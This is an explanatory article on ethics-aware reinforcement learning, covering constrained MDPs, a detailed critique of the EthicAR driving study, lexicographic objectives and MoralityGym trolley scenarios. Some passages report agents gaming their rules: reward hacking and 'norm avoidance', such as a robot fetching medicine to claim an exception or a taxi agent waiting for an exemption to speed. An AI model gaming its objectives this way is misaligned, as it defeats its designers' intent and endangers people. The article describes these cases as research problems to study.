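# Ethics-aware reinforcement learning in autonomous systems: what separates simulation results from deployment

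## What ethics-aware reinforcement learning is and how it is tested

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Ethics-aware reinforcement learning gives the agent an explicit ethical requirement as well as a task. For example, a car should reach its destination without shifting risk onto cyclists, and a controller should distribute water without leaving a village with none. Designers can build the requirement into the reward, a separate count of harm, a limit on that count, or the set of actions the agent may take.

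Ethics-aware reinforcement learning grew out of machine ethics, the study of how machines behave towards people and one another. Researchers in machine ethics mostly worked with formal logic and borrowed from moral philosophy. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, describe the newer approach as treating moral good and evil as further goals that a reward can express, so that standard learning methods can train an agent to pursue them. Most of these agents have acted only in simulators, programs that imitate a street, a power grid or a building. Anyone deciding whether such an agent may act around real people therefore usually starts from a simulator score, and needs to know how that score was produced.

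### A delivery robot in a corridor

A robot that carries parcels along a hospital corridor, among walking staff and patients, can illustrate the basic terms of reinforcement learning. The *state* is the situation at one moment, including where the robot and the people are and which way the people are heading. The robot may see only part of it. An *action* is a move the robot can make, such as going forward, slowing down or waiting. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action from what the robot observes, and learning means changing that rule. An *episode* is one trip from the parcel room to the ward. After every action the robot receives a *reward*, a number that scores progress on the task. In this example, the reward is 100 on delivery and 0 before then.

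Researchers usually model such a task as a Markov decision process. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of each possible next state depends only on the present state and the chosen action.

Rewards that come later count for less. The *discount factor*, written γ and usually set just below 1, shrinks them at every step. With γ = 0.99, a delivery after 20 steps is worth 100 × 0.99²⁰, or about 81.8 points, and a delivery after 30 steps about 74.0. The discount is the only thing that makes this robot hurry. The discounted rewards of an episode add up to its *return*, and the agent looks for the policy π with the highest expected return. Written out term by term, the quantity that Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, have the agent maximise is

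$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^{2} r_2 + \gamma^{3} r_3 + \cdots\right]$$

The first action earns the reward r₀, the second earns r₁, and so on. E is the average over all the trips the policy might produce.

Now suppose that the 20-step trip runs straight through a group of people and bumps into someone on three trips in ten, while the 30-step trip waits until the group has passed and touches nobody. If only return counts, the robot goes through the group, because that trip scores 81.8 and waiting scores 74.0. Even with points subtracted for each bump, a policy that hits people can score the same as one that doesn't. At a penalty of 26 points, for example, the quick policy scores 81.8 − 0.3 × 26 = 74.0.

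Ghasemi and Crowley make this complaint about single-reward designs in general. Such designs combine different moral considerations into one number, which hides the trade-off and encourages the agent to game whatever the number measures. One answer is to score harm or rule-breaking as a *cost*, separate from the reward. In the corridor, each bump adds 1 to the cost. Multi-objective reinforcement learning goes further and uses a separate reward for each goal. It rules out a policy only when some other policy does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one.

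### Putting a limit on harm

Once cost has its own column, a designer can cap it. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) asks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost stays under a limit d:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d$$

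Σ sums over the steps of an episode, from the first to the last, T. At step t, the robot is in state s and takes action a, which earns the reward r and incurs the cost c. Some versions also discount the cost. Without a discount, the total cost is the number of bumps.

Learning algorithms maximise one number well but have no built-in way to respect a side condition. A Lagrange multiplier, written λ, turns the condition into a penalty, so the agent maximises its return minus λ times its cost. The designer chooses the limit d, and the training program adjusts λ to enforce it, raising λ when the average cost is above d and lowering it when the average cost is below d, but never below zero.

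With the limit d set at 0.1 bumps per trip and the multiplier λ starting at zero, the robot barges through and averages 0.3 bumps, so λ rises. Once λ passes 26 points per bump, waiting earns a higher penalized return, and the robot switches. Waiting causes no bumps, which is below the limit, so λ falls until the robot barges through again. The multiplier ends up hovering around 26. The best mixture of the two routes that the limit allows is to barge through on one trip in three, which earns an average return of about 76.6 and still hits someone on one trip in ten.

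It also satisfies the constraint exactly. The limit in a CMDP applies to an average over episodes, so an agent can meet its safety constraint and still regularly cause harm on individual trips. A designer who wants no bumps at all has to set the limit at zero or add a separate mechanism that blocks actions that would cause one while the robot runs.

### When other agents are learning too

Adding a second robot to the corridor changes the model. Ghasemi and Crowley use the standard extension, a stochastic game, in which each agent has its own actions and its own reward, and the next state depends on all the agents' actions. For the first robot, the second is part of the surroundings. This causes no trouble as long as the second robot keeps to a fixed policy, because the same action in the same state then always has the same chances of success.

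If the second robot is also learning, those chances shift. Suppose it begins by giving way, so the first robot learns to keep going. The second robot, always stuck, then learns to push in, and the first robot's habit now causes collisions. The first robot's earlier experience no longer predicts how the second will behave, and when the first adjusts, the second will face the same problem. The first robot may therefore exceed a CMDP limit this week that it met last week, even though its own policy has not changed.

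With several agents, the designer must also decide how returns should be distributed among them. For example, one joint policy might give two agents returns of 10 and 2, while another gives them 5 each. Maximising the total return selects the first policy, while maximising the lowest return selects the second. Both objectives are common, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either.

People also adapt, whether or not anyone models them as learners. For example, nurses who find that the robot always stops for them will start walking in front of it. According to AIhub's *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (2022), a benchmark task may be static, while a deployed agent's actions change its own environment and neighbouring ones.

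### Why the training happens in simulators

A robot learning by trial and error starts out moving more or less at random, and the multiplier described above rises only after the robot has exceeded its limit. Training a careful policy therefore involves a great many bumps, which hurt nobody in a simulator.

Simulation also makes it easier to gather the millions of steps of experience that a learning algorithm often needs, because a computer can run them faster than real time and in many copies at once. It can restart a trip from any point and stage on demand a situation that a real corridor might produce once a year. This matters a good deal for ethics, because the dilemmas that researchers care about are too rare in ordinary life to supply enough data.

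Someone building a simulation must decide in advance how fast the simulated people walk, how they react, whether they carry trays or push wheelchairs, and what counts as hurting them. *Choosing the Arena*, a review of 87 studies of robot navigation by Haja, Kelmoua and colleagues, starts from the premise that the choice among existing simulators also strongly affects how robust the policy is, how much experience the agent needs and how well the behaviour transfers to a physical robot. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a policy behaves in its simulator and how it behaves in the world.

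### What researchers have built so far

The most comprehensive review of the field is *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024). The researchers searched seven databases for work published before 4 January 2024 that combined reinforcement learning with terms such as "machine ethics" or "value alignment". They found 605 results and narrowed them to the relevant papers, which the review counts as 62 in one place and 48 in another. Publications rose steadily from 2020 and peaked in 2023. The review lists papers by category without totals, so the figures below come from counting the entries. A paper can appear in more than one category, and some papers do not appear in every list.

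| What the review sorted | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Part of the learning system that carries the ethics | Reward function 22, policy 8, value function 3, objective function 2, other 4 |
| Type of reinforcement learning | Ordinary 14, multi-objective 13, inverse 7, constrained or safe 3, partially observable 2, other 5 |
| Source of the ethics | Human expert values 13, rules or duties 12, consequences 11, virtues 4, unspecified 5 |
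| Test setting | Motion planning with conflicting goals or values 10, fair sharing of resources 7, forbidden or preferred states 6, sophisticated simulations 2, other 10 |

Changing the reward is by far the most common method. In inverse reinforcement learning, the third-largest type, the agent infers a reward function by watching someone behave well. Only three papers use constrained or safe methods, which is surprising because a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a natural way to express "do the task, but keep harm below this level". The search terms may partly explain the low count. An engineer who caps the collision rate of a robot arm will probably describe the work as safety without mentioning ethics, so the search would have missed it.

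The row on sources of ethics is less certain than it looks, because most of the papers do not specify which ethical theory they follow and Vishwanath and colleagues had to infer it. Most also do not specify who decided what counts as right. The reviewers warn that developers' own moral judgements can enter the methods this way, a hazard they call "anecdotal ethics".

The test environments are mostly small. Of the ten motion-planning papers, two have an agent learn to play Pac-Man without eating the ghosts, and four, all from one team, use a "public civility game" in which an agent has to put rubbish in a bin rather than throw it at others. Many of the resource-sharing and forbidden-state papers use grid worlds, boards of squares on which an agent moves one cell at a time. The two environments that the reviewers call moderately sophisticated simulate an electricity grid and a financial market.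 Teams seldom use the same environment, and they generally compare their agent with one that has no ethical component at all. Doing better than that agent shows that the ethical component had an effect, but is little evidence that the method is better than other ethics-aware methods.

The review doesn't say how many of the studies tested a physical or deployed system, and it has no category for them. Some may be in its "other" group, which is varied and includes film recommendation and a robot chef that learns what its owner likes to eat. But if there had been many physical trials, the review would very likely have given them their own category.

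Later reviews do not fill the gap. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) covers machine ethics as a whole and finds few evaluations of ethical performance and no standard way to measure it. It does describe experiments with physical robots. In one, a small wheeled robot had to keep a "human" from reaching a virtual hole in the floor. In another, a humanoid robot had to weigh a person's orders against that person's safety. Other robots played the people in both experiments. Neither of the tested robots had learned its behavior through reinforcement learning; each predicted the consequences of its possible actions and then picked one. *Testing reinforcement learning systems* (Sunba, Hassine and Ahmed) reviews 49 studies from 2013 to May 2025 on how to test such systems, with or without an ethical component, and lists the lack of validation in real-world applications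 among the main gaps.

The only count of how papers test their systems comes from a neighbouring field, AI agents for social good. Of the 112 papers that *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (2026) reviews, 46 are purely conceptual, 33 stop at simulation, 23 report a small-scale test and 5 report a field deployment. Those agents need not use reinforcement learning, so the proportions do not carry over to ethics-aware reinforcement learning. They do show that deployment can be rare even in a field where papers constantly discuss benefit to real communities.

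### Three questions that one score can seem to answer

Suppose a paper reports that the corridor robot, once trained, bumped into someone on 10% of 10,000 simulated trips, exactly at its limit.

The bump rate is direct evidence of whether the agent learnt the stated objective. Ten thousand trips are enough to estimate it to within about 0.6 of a percentage point, and repeating the training from different random starting points would show whether the team was lucky. But this evidence covers only what the score measures, and two policies with the same bump rate may differ in whom they bump. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, notes that trial-and-error learning does not guarantee exactly what a system has learnt.

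Running more trips does not help if the robot's objective leaves out a harm. A count of bumps misses a patient with a walking frame who has to flatten herself against the wall, and a patient who has fallen and whom the robot drives past. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) simulates the second kind of failure. A delivery robot crosses a narrow bridge from which people may fall into dangerous water. It has a duty to avoid pushing anyone in and a duty to break off its delivery and rescue anyone who is drowning. A limit on collisions can express only the first duty, so a robot that let everyone drown could still have a perfect collision record.

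An agent can also satisfy the letter of a rule by changing the circumstances so that an exception applies. Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance* and likens it to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what the designer wanted. If the corridor rule were "keep half a metre from people unless carrying urgent medicine", a robot might learn to pick up a box of medicine before every trip, which would keep its violation count at zero.

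A robot that behaves well in a simulated hospital corridor may not do so in a real one, which has wet floors, visitors who stop to stare, and nurses who have worked out that the robot gives way. Knoks and Slavkovik list this failure of moral behaviour to carry over to new environments among the known problems of training agents on human feedback. Ghasemi and Crowley propose testing for it by swapping the agent's partners or reversing its incentives, then checking whether its conduct stays the same. Experimenters can easily do this in the simulator. A policy that fails should not be used in a hospital, but passing shows only that the policy can handle the changes the experimenter thought of.

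## Reading a simulation result: a driving agent trained to reduce risk to others

EthicAR is a driving agent that learned in a simulator to reach its destination while limiting the risk it creates for everyone on the road. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, tested it on recorded American city traffic. By their measure, it exposed other road users to less than a fifth of the risk that an ordinary learning agent did. The study suits a close reading because Li and Okhrin printed most of their formulas and settings and released their code.

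Any figure from the study needs a date beside it, because the paper has changed. Li and Okhrin posted it in August 2025, and the latest version, dated 7 November 2025, has a new title: Li and Okhrin's *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025). In the August abstract they wrote that they had validated the agent on real-world traffic datasets. In November they wrote that they had used closed-loop simulations derived from such datasets, which is more accurate. ("Closed-loop" means that the agent's own actions determine where its car goes next.)

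The main result changed too. In the November version, Li and Okhrin report 25–45% fewer conflicts across two benchmarks and five training runs with different random seeds. The August result is an average risk score, which also depends on how severe a collision would be, so neither result can be used to confirm the other. The formulas, settings and risk scores below come from the August version.

### How EthicAR chooses a path, and how the path gets a risk score

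Every tenth of a second, EthicAR receives its own car's speed and heading, its distance from the edges of the road, and two points on the route ahead. It also receives the relative positions and speeds of the eight nearest vehicles and the four nearest pedestrians or cyclists. It uses these inputs and a memory of recent steps to pick a target speed, a target sideways position and a time of up to two seconds in which to reach them. Conventional control software then plans a smooth path, steers and accelerates.

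During training, another program gives each planned path a risk score. It starts with the probability of a collision. The program estimates where each road user will be at every moment of the plan, and how uncertain that estimate is. It then checks whether the outline of the car would overlap the outline of the other road user at the most likely position. If the outlines never overlap, the collision probability is zero. If they do, the program measures the distance between the car and that position in units of the estimate's uncertainty. Calling this distance D, Li and Okhrin's formula reduces to

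$$P = e^{-D^2/2}$$

A path straight through the predicted position scores 1, a path one unit away scores 0.61 and a path two units away 0.14.

It is safer to read P as a measure of closeness than as an ordinary probability. A path through a person's predicted position scores 1 even when the prediction is so uncertain that the person could be anywhere within several metres. Overtaking a cyclist with ten centimetres to spare scores 0, provided that the outlines don't overlap at the predicted position.

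Next comes harm, H, which runs from 0 to 1. The equation comes from earlier work by Maximilian Geisslinger and colleagues on planning ethical paths:

$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1 \Delta v - c_a}}$$

Here c₀ is 4.457 and c₁ is 0.177, while cₐ adjusts for a blow from the side (0.244) or the rear (−0.431). Δv is the effective collision speed, which is roughly how abruptly the collision changes a party's motion. For party A in a collision with party B, it is

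$$\Delta v_A = \frac{m_B\,u}{m_A + m_B}, \qquad u^2 = v_A^2 - 2 v_A v_B \cos\alpha + v_B^2$$

where m is mass, v is speed, α is the angle between their directions of travel and u is the speed of one party relative to the other.

Suppose a 2,000 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) hits a 75 kg pedestrian who is standing still, so the relative speed u is 10 metres per second. Because the pedestrian is much lighter, their effective collision speed is 2,000/2,075 × 10, or about 9.6 metres per second, while the car's is 75/2,075 × 10, or about 0.4.

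Mass is also the only thing in the printed formula that distinguishes a pedestrian from a car. Li and Okhrin list one set of constants for everyone, so the formula doesn't reflect that a pedestrian has no seat belt or steel frame. They chose to treat all road users equally, but note that a designer could give pedestrians and cyclists a higher weighting.

The paper gives no unit for Δv, so the harm calculated from these speeds depends on which unit is assumed. In metres per second, the unit of the car's top speed in the settings, the pedestrian's harm is 0.06 and the car's is 0.012 (leaving out the angle adjustment). In kilometres per hour, they are 0.84 and 0.014. A 36 km/h impact with a pedestrian therefore counts as nearly negligible with the first unit and close to the worst possible with the second.

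The reported results suggest that the harm formula uses speed in kilometres per hour. In one left-turn example, the standard agent's risk to others reaches 0.7. Since the probability P can't exceed 1, harm must be at least 0.7, which requires an effective collision speed of about 30. If that speed were in metres per second, it would equal 108 km/h, and two cars of equal weight would have to approach each other at 216 km/h to reach it. EthicAR's car can't go above 80 km/h. The formula could still use metres per second if the reported risk adds up the risks to several road users. The code should show which explanation is right, and is worth checking before relying on the risk scores.

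Risk is the product of the two quantities, R = P × H. For each encounter, the program keeps the highest risk over the planned path, once for EthicAR's car and once for the other party.

### From risk to an ethical cost

The ethical cost has three parts with equal weights:

$$J_{\text{ethical}} = 3.33\,J_B + 3.33\,J_E + 3.33\,J_M$$

J_B is the average risk over everyone involved, including the agent's own car. J_E is the average gap between one party's risk and another's, so it penalises inequality. J_M takes the worst harm that anyone would suffer in a collision, however unlikely the collision, and raises it to a power of at least 1.

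In the standing-pedestrian example, with P at 0.1 and the power in J_M at 1, the worst-harm part supplies about 87% of the cost, whichever unit of speed the formula uses. Making the collision less likely doesn't reduce that part while the two paths still overlap, so the agent has to either slow down or remove the overlap entirely. Much of what the agent learns from the cost is therefore to slow down where paths cross. As printed, the formula would apply the worst-harm part even to people far from the car, but the program presumably counts only people whose predicted path overlaps the car's, since Li and Okhrin found costs close to zero for most of the training.

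The equality part of the formula can favour a path that makes one person worse off and nobody safer. Suppose a pedestrian has a risk of 0.10 and the car's occupant 0.02. The average is 0.06 and the gap is 0.08, which add up to 0.14. If the car takes a path that raises the occupant's risk to 0.08 and leaves the pedestrian's unchanged, the average rises to 0.09 but the gap shrinks to 0.02, so the total falls to 0.11, a better score. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake. The reported results don't show EthicAR doing this, but the formula permits it.

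For comparison, Li and Okhrin also trained agents with a "selfish" cost, which is ten times the average risk to the agent's own car and excludes the risk to everyone else.

### Training and test

EthicAR learns under a cost limit, using the same kind of rising and falling multiplier as the corridor robot. Li and Okhrin tried limits of 0.6, 0.75 and 1.0. The agent is rewarded for keeping up speed, making progress and driving smoothly. It gains 25 points for arriving and loses 15 for leaving the road, 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The "standard" agent, which learns from this reward alone, therefore has some incentive to avoid collisions and a stronger one to avoid hitting pedestrians and cyclists.

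Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so an agent that learned equally from all its experience would see mostly uneventful driving. Like many learning agents, EthicAR stores past steps and trains on samples of them. It samples a step more often when it badly mispredicted the future reward or cost at that step. The larger of the two errors gets more weight, up to five times the other's. Because cost is usually near zero and occasionally jumps, EthicAR replays high-risk moments more often. In Li and Okhrin's training curves for a limit of 1.0, only the full version of EthicAR settles below the limit, not the versions without this replay method or without the memory.

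Li and Okhrin trained the agents in MetaDrive, a simulator that can rebuild recorded traffic. The recordings came from the Waymo Open Dataset, which Waymo, a self-driving car company, collected in six American cities. The agents trained on 1,300 recorded scenarios for 1.5 million steps of a tenth of a second each, or about 42 hours of driving. Li and Okhrin then tested them on 75 unseen scenarios, which helps detect whether an agent has only memorised its training routes. But those scenarios come from the same dataset, so they can't show, for example, how the agents would drive in a country with different road habits.

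### What happened to the risk

With the cost limit at 0.6, the ethical agent's average risk to others was 0.071 ± 0.074, 82% lower than the standard agent's 0.398 ± 0.177. The selfish version of EthicAR, whose cost left out everyone else, averaged 0.099 ± 0.070.

The selfish agent achieved 0.299 of the 0.327 total reduction, or about 91%. At the other two limits, the shares were 78% and 93%. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on penalizing the agent for harm to others.

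Li and Okhrin attribute the selfish agent's good record to the way road users interact, since a car that drives smoothly for its own sake creates fewer hazards for those around it. A simpler reason may be that both parties to a collision share the same P in the formulas, so an agent that makes a crash less likely for itself also makes it less likely for the other party. When two cars weigh the same, their effective collision speeds are also equal, so the selfish and ethical agents have nearly the same incentive to drive carefully.

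The interests of the car and the other road user diverge when the other road user is much lighter. In the pedestrian example, the pedestrian's harm is about five times the car's if speed is in metres per second and nearly sixty times if it is in kilometres per hour. A car trained to minimise only its own risk therefore has little incentive to avoid hitting a pedestrian. An ethical cost should make the most difference in encounters with pedestrians and cyclists, but the August tables combine all other road users in one figure. A breakdown by type of road user would be the most useful addition to this study.

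The ± figures also need careful reading, because Li and Okhrin don't define them. They are probably standard deviations, which measure how widely individual results spread around the average, but the spread could be over scenarios, moments or training runs. For the ethical agent, the spread is larger than the average. Since risk can't be negative, most results must be low and a few much higher, which the average doesn't show. The gap of 0.028 between the selfish and ethical agents is less than half of either spread, but it could still reflect a small difference that is consistent across very varied scenarios. Comparing the two agents scenario by scenario would show whether it does, though 75 scenarios are few for judging rare events.

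Li and Okhrin also trained simpler agents, which allow the same comparison several more times. The table gives average risk to others for each.

| Agent | Cost limit | Selfish cost | Ethical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost subtracted from the reward, no constraint | none | 0.164 ± 0.112 | 0.158 ± 0.135 |
| Constraint, but no memory of recent steps | 0.6 | 0.158 ± 0.131 | 0.213 ± 0.193 |
| | 0.75 | 0.137 ± 0.102 | 0.145 ± 0.121 |
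| | 1.0 | 0.129 ± 0.113 | 0.166 ± 0.154 |
| Constraint, but no extra replay of surprising moments | 0.6 | 0.154 ± 0.128 | 0.165 ± 0.135 |
| | 0.75 | 0.128 ± 0.100 | 0.139 ± 0.121 |
| | 1.0 | 0.176 ± 0.116 | 0.134 ± 0.112 |
| Full EthicAR | 0.6 | 0.099 ± 0.070 | 0.071 ± 0.074 |
| | 0.75 | 0.157 ± 0.131 | 0.088 ± 0.088 |
| | 1.0 | 0.119 ± 0.116 | 0.099 ± 0.076 |

The ethical cost produced less risk to others than the selfish cost in five of the ten pairs, including all three for the full version of EthicAR, and more risk in the other five. Li and Okhrin conclude that the simpler agents trained badly and so never learned what the ethical cost was meant to teach. That explanation fits the training curves, but it also means that the benefit of the ethical cost depends on one design, and that someone who copied the cost into a different learning system could not count on it.

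In the table, tightening the limit from 1.0 to 0.75 to 0.6 reduced the risk at each step only for the ethical version of EthicAR, from 0.099 to 0.088 to 0.071. The selfish version's risk rose from 0.119 to 0.157 and then fell to 0.099, which contradicts the paper's claim that tightening the limit reduced the risk in both versions. The selfish version's changes between settings are also larger than the gap of 0.028 between the two versions at the strictest limit, which is a reason not to rely much on that gap.

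Even the comparison at a shared limit of 0.6 isn't quite fair, because the limit applies to a different cost for each agent. In the pedestrian example with P at 0.1, the ethical cost is at least 18 times the selfish one. The limit is therefore much tighter for the ethical agent, which might drive more carefully for that reason alone.

Li and Okhrin were surprised that, at cost limits of 0.6 and 0.75, the ethical agent's own car was at lower risk than the selfish agent's (0.029 against 0.041, and 0.031 against 0.044). They see this as evidence that protecting others also protects oneself. But training gives a constrained agent no incentive to reduce its cost further once it is under the limit, so the selfish agent may simply have reached its limit sooner and stopped improving. At a limit of 1.0 the order reversed, with a risk of 0.031 for the ethical agent and 0.025 for the selfish one.

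All these scores come from testing the agents with the same risk formula that Li and Okhrin used to train them. They are good evidence that EthicAR learned its objective and could apply it to unfamiliar recordings, but weaker evidence of safety, because a flaw in the formula, such as its insensitivity to close passes, would affect both the training and the test.

The most independent check uses time to collision, the number of seconds before two road users would hit each other if both kept their speed and course. Li and Okhrin looked for moments when this was under two seconds and risk to others was above 0.25. The ethical agent had three isolated cases, the selfish agent had somewhat more, and the standard agent had the most. However, one of the two criteria still depends on the risk formula, and the time to collision covers only other vehicles.

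The August results don't include the number of actual collisions over the 75 test scenarios or how often each agent reached its destination. Arrival rates matter because a car that barely moves rarely endangers anyone. EthicAR probably didn't just stand still, since the agents earned similar rewards in training. In November, Li and Okhrin compared conflict rates at matched task success, which is the right kind of comparison for this problem.

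### Four difficult moments in traffic

Li and Okhrin also describe four test scenarios in detail. In one, the car follows a cyclist along a two-lane road with heavy oncoming traffic. The standard agent and both simplified versions try to overtake through a narrow gap, while EthicAR stays behind the cyclist and keeps its risk to others at about 0.1. In another, a driver turns right into the path of the agent's car, which has right of way. The standard agent and the version without extra replay both hit the turning car. EthicAR makes room for a cyclist beside it, then lets the driver in.

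The remaining two scenarios involve left turns. In one, the standard agent comes within 0.4 seconds of a collision, and in the other it crashes. EthicAR slows down and gives way both times.

These are sensible ways to drive, and the cases help show what a lower risk score looks like on the road. But Li and Okhrin picked the cases, so we can't tell from them how often EthicAR behaves this well. In all four, slowing down is safer for everybody and only takes more time, though Li and Okhrin present them as everyday ethical dilemmas. EthicAR never has to choose between two people who can't both be protected, so the examples show that it can be cautious but not how it would divide a risk it couldn't avoid.

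### What the simulator supplied

Li and Okhrin assume a reliable perception system that gives EthicAR accurate, up-to-date positions and speeds, so the result doesn't show how the agent would handle a cyclist hidden behind a van or a pedestrian whom the cameras mistake for a signpost. The agent also receives data on only the four nearest pedestrians or cyclists, so at a busy crossing it may miss a fifth who steps out.

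Calculating the cost also required forecasts of where other road users would go. The program used a trained prediction model for other vehicles, but for pedestrians and cyclists it took the path each person followed in the recording and added random noise. The agent was never given these recorded paths directly, so it can drive without them. But its training signal came from forecasts that were always roughly right about where people were going. Real forecasts can be completely wrong, for example when a pedestrian starts to cross and then turns back. Adding noise to the true path doesn't reproduce that kind of mistake. Li and Okhrin acknowledge this limitation and propose adding real predictions for pedestrians and cyclists before any deployment.

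The remaining question is whether the recorded road users could react to EthicAR's car. Waymo's *Waymax*, a different simulator, offers two of the several ways to build a simulation from recordings. In log replay, all other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the agent does. In the second, vehicles keep to their recorded routes but speed up or slow down according to the traffic around them.

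Li and Okhrin don't specify in the August paper which kind they used. The words "closed-loop" and "interactive" in the November abstract don't settle it either, because a simulation is closed-loop if the agent's own car responds to its commands. Pedestrians and cyclists almost certainly followed the recording, because the cost is calculated as if their recorded future were the true one, and that would be wrong if anyone stepped aside. The evidence for vehicles is weaker. In the right-turn scenario, a driver pulls out in front of two agents that have right of way and gets hit. A recorded driver would do this because it couldn't see them, but careless human drivers do it too.

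The setting in the released code would show whether the simulation used log replay. Until someone checks it, the cautious assumption is that it did, in which case some of the results mean less. Giving way would always be the winning strategy, because other cars could never brake in response to EthicAR's. The lower risk to EthicAR's own car could come only from the path it took through traffic that didn't react to it, and not from other drivers responding to its courtesy, as Li and Okhrin's appeal to interaction might suggest.

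## Writing down an ethical requirement and counting its violations

Li and Okhrin stated EthicAR's ethical requirement as a limit on its expected cost. They could instead have subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward, ranked safety strictly above progress, or given the car a budget of violations for each trip. Even with the same definition of harm, these four designs can produce agents that behave quite differently, so a designer has to decide how to use the count of harms as well as which harms to include.

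### A fixed penalty or a limit

With a fixed penalty, the corridor robot pushes through on every trip if the penalty is below 26 points per bump and always waits if it is above. A designer who would accept an average of 0.1 bumps can't get it by adjusting the penalty, because the average drops straight from 0.3 to zero. The designer can instead set a limit of 0.1 on the average directly.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that the same thing can happen in a problem with one variable. Suppose a program must choose x between 0 and π/2 to make cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The right answer is x = π/6, but if the limit is replaced with a penalty of c × sin x, no value of c leads to that answer. If c is less than 1, the program picks π/2, where sin x is 1 and breaks the limit. If c is greater than 1, it picks 0, where sin x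 is 0 and satisfies the limit, but cos x is as large as it can be.

They found a similar pattern when training a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalties spread over six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. The closest one overshot it, and the classifier was 74% accurate. With a multiplier that adjusted during training, 15 of the 20 step sizes they tried hit the target, and accuracy was 84%. A finer search might have found a suitable penalty, as they acknowledge, but every attempt requires a full training run.

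They also argue that constraints make developers easier to hold accountable. An inspector can check whether a robot stays within a limit of 0.1 bumps per trip. A penalty of 20 points per bump sets no limit to check, and a developer can lower it to 15 in what looks like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues therefore recommend penalties for preferences and constraints for requirements. A hospital might prefer a quiet robot but require one that doesn't knock patients over. They concede that an agent can satisfy a constraint on its training data and break it on new data, though a penalty protects no better against that.

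### Ranking safety above everything else

A strict or "lexicographic" ordering works like a dictionary, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a series of filters. If J₁ is a policy's expected safety and J₂ its expected return on the task, then

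$$\Pi_1 = \arg\max_{\pi} J_1(\pi), \qquad \Pi_2 = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_1} J_2(\pi)$$

Π₁ contains the safest policies, and Π₂ contains the policies in Π₁ that do the task best. Unlike a limit, an ordering doesn't require the designer to name an acceptable level of harm. Skalse and colleagues suggest using an ordering when someone wants the safest possible policy but doesn't know how safe an agent can be in the environment.

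A drawback of ordering the objectives is that even a tiny difference in safety outweighs the task. If every trip down the corridor carries a one-in-a-million chance of a bump, the safest policy is to stay in the parcel room. Something similar happened in one of Skalse and colleagues' tests, a grid with unsafe squares in which the agent moved in a random direction a tenth of the time. One of their ordered agents was the safest of all the agents tested but earned no reward. Two others, which used different learning algorithms, earned more reward than the constrained agents and were about as safe as most of them, so this outcome isn't inevitable.

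A simulated road junction with dense traffic produced the opposite failure. All the agents, including the ordered ones, crashed about as often as an agent that acted at random, yet they still learned to collect more reward for reaching their destination. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, because the ordered agents turned to their second objective when the first proved too hard. That description would not suit a real road, where someone who knew only that the designers had ranked safety above progress would expect the car to wait rather than drive on and crash.

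Designers can relax a strict ordering by adding a tolerance. Alcaraz gives the example of an agent with three possible actions. The first has no expected violations and earns 10 points, the second has 0.2 and earns 15, and the third has 1 and earns 20. Under a strict ordering, the agent chooses the first action, but with a tolerance of 0.3 violations, it chooses the second. The tolerance applies to each decision, so losses of safety can add up over an episode. For a similar algorithm, Skalse and colleagues prove that the total loss of safety is at most τ/(1 − γ), where τ is the tolerance and γ is the discount factor. With a tolerance of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.99, this upper bound is 30 violations.

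An ordering also doesn't stop an agent from using a loophole. In one version of a simulated taxi task, Alcaraz's agent learned to wait until evening, when late taxis carrying a passenger were exempt from the speed limit. It then drove fast, and its violation count stayed at zero.

### Ordered norms in MoralityGym

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of ordered requirements. It consists of 98 small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. The agent has to reach a goal square while runaway trolleys head for people, animals or robots. Depending on the scenario, it can pull levers to divert a trolley or push a bystander onto the track.

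Each dilemma comes with a ranked list of norms, which Rosen and colleagues call a morality chain. A policy gets a score between 0 and 1 for how well it follows each norm on average, and the overall score is a weighted mean of these. The lowest-ranked norm, number k, has a weight of 1. The weight of every other norm depends on the weights below it:

$$w_k = 1, \qquad w_{i-1} = \frac{w_i + w_{i+1} + \cdots + w_k + 1}{\beta}$$

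β is the smallest difference in a norm's score that matters. If it is 0.01, two norms have weights of 200 and 1, and three have weights of 20,200, 200 and 1. The smallest meaningful improvement on a higher norm therefore outweighs perfect behaviour on all the lower ones.

In one scenario, a trolley is heading for five people. The agent can do nothing, pull a lever that sends the trolley towards three others, or push a bystander in front of it. The formula gives these scores:

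| Agent's choice | Deaths | Score if avoiding personal harm ranks first | Score if minimising deaths ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Swapping the ranking of the two norms turns the worst choice into the best. Under the first ranking, two extra deaths change the score by only 0.002, so anyone comparing agents should look at the scores for individual norms as well as the total.

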